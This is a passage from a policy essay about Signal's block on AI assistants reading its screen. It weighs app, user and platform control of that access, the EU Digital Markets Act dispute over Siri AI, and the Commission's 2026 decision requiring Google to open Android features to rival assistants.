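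Ben bought the phone, and he may want help with what is on it. Cluley, in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, acknowledges that some people find it very convenient to have an assistant read the screen and add events to their calendar. Other uses matter more. A man might need a translation of his grandmother's message, and a blind woman might want to know what is in a photo a friend sent without a description. Someone with a poor memory might ask what the family agreed about Sunday.

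People also need screenshots, for example to keep threats as evidence, and Signal's block can interfere with magnifiers too.

These are good objections to blocking screenshots, but much weaker objections to what Signal is asking for. If the system could refuse an assistant and still allow an ordinary screenshot, the person saving evidence would lose nothing. A magnifier could also work, as long as the system didn't treat it as an AI agent. People who dislike the current block on these grounds therefore have reason to support Signal's first request.

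The blind woman's case is different because the assistant is her aid. An AI opt-out would still let her take screenshots but would stop the assistant from describing the photo. She could save the photo and show it to an assistant outside Signal, but that would create another copy, which is worse for her friend's privacy than letting the assistant read the screen once. Any opt-out that she couldn't override would harm her to uphold a principle that her friend might not want applied.

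The user's claim to decide is weakest when no one has really made a choice. Ben can weigh the risk to his own messages only if he knows about it, and Reuters' tests of Meta's Muse showed that a permission granted during setup can cover far more than the person had in mind. Even if Ben is well informed, he is agreeing to let the assistant read Ana's words as well as his own.

### The case for the system maker

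A rule made by Apple or Google would work the same way in every app. People would have one menu to learn, and the rule would protect them even in the thousands of apps whose developers will never think about assistants. Apple and Google can also detect every way an assistant can capture what an app displays, while Signal can detect little outside its own window.

This is a strong argument for having the system maker enforce the rule, but a weaker one for letting it choose the rule. Phones already separate these roles for cameras. The app asks for access, the user decides, and the system enforces the decision. Apple and Google could likewise enforce screen-reading rules set by the app, the user or both.

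Apple and Google also have an interest in the outcome, because they want people to use their assistants, and an assistant that can read more apps is more useful. They may still choose well, and Apple's list of excluded apps is evidence that they sometimes limit themselves. But a company that sets its own limits can also loosen them, as Google did when it began keeping Gemini chats longer for people who have turned off their history.

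### Three ways to build the control

Letting the app set a flag would come closest to what Signal wants. Android's secure-window flag already works this way, except that it also blocks screenshots. Apple's Excluded Apps is a list that the user keeps. In the remaining design, developers would mark only the sensitive parts of a screen, as Android already lets them do to keep some accessibility services out.

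| Design | Who is protected | What is lost | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag set by the app | Everyone in the chat, on each phone with the updated app | The assistant's help with that app, unless the user can override the flag | A company could block assistants that help its customers compare prices or cancel |
| A list kept by the user | People who find the list, and those who write to them | The assistant's help with every app on the list | Someone who can unlock the phone could quietly take Signal off the list, or the system maker could bury it in a menu |
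| Marks on parts of the screen | People whose information carries a mark | Help with the marked parts | If senders could add marks, a scammer could hide a message from an assistant that warns about fraud |

Apps could hide only the sensitive parts of a screen from the assistant. This may be a good compromise for a banking app, which could hide the account number and leave the instructions readable. It would help less in a messenger, where almost everything on the screen is somebody's message. Signal could hide names and messages and leave the menus readable, so that a user could ask how to mute a chat, but the assistant could then read only slightly more than if Signal blocked the whole window.

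Marking individual messages is harder still, because someone has to decide which ones are sensitive. If software decides, it has to read the messages first, and it can miss many sensitive ones, as Recall's filter probably would with Ana's clinic appointment. If Ana decides as she writes, she has to remember every time, and anyone who gets hold of the chat can use the marks to find the sensitive messages.

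For a messenger, the best of these designs is probably a flag that the app turns on by default and the user can override. Ben might see a prompt asking whether the assistant may read this screen once, and the same prompt would work for the blind woman. The override weakens Ana's protection, since Ben can say yes. But it solves most of the problem with shops and subscription services, because customers could override those apps' flags too.

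A flag that nobody could override would protect Ana better, but it would give every developer the same power. Apple and Google could reserve it for secure messengers, but they would then control the choice again, because they would have to decide which apps qualify.

Signal could give Ana more say without any such privilege. It already lets one person set a timer that deletes messages from both phones, and it could add a similar setting for assistants. If Ana turned it on for her chat with Ben, his copy of Signal would apply the flag and show him why. Ben could still photograph the screen, but he would know that Ana had asked him not to share the chat with an assistant. At present she can tell him that only in a message.

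### Apple and the European Union

Rules about what an assistant may read also affect which assistants can compete. If only Siri can see an iPhone's screen, a rival will be less useful there even if its model is better. Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act addresses this by requiring the makers of certain dominant operating systems to give other companies free and effective access to the features that the makers' own services use.

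In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (June 2026), Apple blames regulators for Siri AI's absence from European iPhones. It says an "extreme interpretation" of the Digital Markets Act would require it to give any assistant direct access to users' private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. It warns that security researchers have already shown how someone could hijack an AI system to steal passwords and photos.

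Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. Apple says the European Commission, which enforces the act, rejected this plan and all of Apple's other proposals. Apple didn't explain in its statement how the intermediary would select what to pass on, so it is hard to judge whether it would have protected users, held back rivals or both.

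According to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, the Commission's answer is that users should choose whether to accept the risks of a rival assistant, while governments deal with specific and serious problems. The website anintent, a weak source, reports a different version of the negotiation, in which Apple asked for a blanket 18-month exemption from the act and regulators refused. The two versions may describe the same plan. For up to 18 months, Siri AI would have had access that its rivals were still waiting for, which Apple could fairly describe as a gradual rollout and a regulator as an exemption.

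Pixel Envy also notes that Apple offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU, even though macOS puts relatively few restrictions on other companies' software. If rival assistants were too dangerous to allow beside Siri AI, the Mac would seem a riskier place to offer it than the iPhone. The law probably explains this better than security does, because the Commission brought iOS and iPadOS under these rules in 2023 and 2024, but not macOS.

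Apple is right that an assistant with this much access is dangerous if someone hijacks it. But prompt injection is a risk for Siri AI too, so Apple's argument supports strict conditions for every assistant, including its own. Apple and Signal both appeal to privacy, but Apple objects to rivals reading Ana's message on Ben's iPhone, while Signal objects to Apple reading it too.

### What Google must open to rivals

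The Commission has gone further with Google. On 16 July 2026 it adopted a binding decision requiring Google to give other companies' AI services equal access to Android features, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, including the gestures and spoken phrases that summon an assistant. Google must open nearly all of them in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It must do so free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own.

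Five of the features bear directly on what an assistant can read. In the Commission's description, the app has a say over some of them but not others:

| What a rival assistant can use | Whose agreement the Commission mentions | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Data that apps store on the phone for assistants | The app's and the user's | Yes |
| Tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | The app's and the user's | Yes |
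| Screen contents and location, used for suggestions | The user's | Yes |
| A live feed from the screen, microphone, camera and speakers | The user's, on the same terms as for Google | No |
| Operating an app through its screen | The user's | Yes |

Signal can already avoid the first two by not taking part. The other three involve the screen, and for those the Commission mentions only the user, which is close to the opposite of Signal's first request.

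The Commission even presents some of the things that worry Signal as benefits. Its examples include an assistant that suggests replies in chat apps and one that proposes a restaurant, unprompted, while the user is chatting with a friend. To do that in Signal, an assistant would have to read the chat as it happened. The phone's owner would have consented to this, but the friend would not have.

An assistant may need a certificate to make suggestions based on the screen but not to receive a continuous feed of it. This gap is strange, but it is less alarming than it looks because Android already lets ordinary apps record the screen with the user's permission.

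None of this has to conflict with Signal's request. The decision is about equal treatment, so Android can presumably give a rival an empty outline of a protected window if it gives Gemini the same. An opt-out for developers would fit the rule as long as it applied to Gemini too. Extra warnings could be more of a problem, because Google may not burden rivals with "unnecessarily cumbersome settings" or additional friction. A prompt that appeared only for other companies' assistants would probably break that rule, even if it gave Ben information he ought to have.

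#### Who checks the rivals

In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), economists at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, called the Commission's April draft "substantive and well-targeted" and expected it to curb Google's advantage. The final decision gives some control back to Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that Google, or a certifier it approves, will decide which rivals qualify for the five restricted features. The table above lists four of these, and the fifth covers changes to the phone's settings.

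Some of the conditions are vague. An assistant must, for example, be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which, according to the analysis, is much harder for regulators to check than a technical specification. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. That could protect people from a hijacked agent, but it also gives Google a way to remove a competitor.

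Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction with the Commission's earlier decision about Apple, which concerned access for other companies' connected devices. The Commission wrote then that a company can't choose for itself who benefits from the act. It also held that only the integrity of the system can justify restrictions, and that lawmakers had considered and rejected security and data protection as separate grounds. On that reading, Apple's privacy argument had little legal weight in June. Five weeks later, the Commission let Google screen rival assistants partly for their privacy and security.

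The most likely explanation, which Wolters Kluwer also suggests, is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones or watches. If so, Apple's warning had some merit, and the Google decision could be a model for iPhones. But that decision binds only Google, and it lets Google screen rivals without giving Gemini an 18-month head start.

As a result, Signal will have to deal with more assistants. Its Android block reacts when an assistant requests the screen through the existing interface. Google may well give rivals' assistants access to the screen in another way for unprompted suggestions, and the block might not detect this. Ana could also have friends whose phones run five different assistants, each with its own rules about what it keeps.

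Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, after other companies and the Commission have had a chance to comment. Signal could use that consultation to ask Google to require certified assistants to respect an app's opt-out. Google would first have to build the opt-out, and under the equal-access rule it would have to apply the same limit to Gemini.
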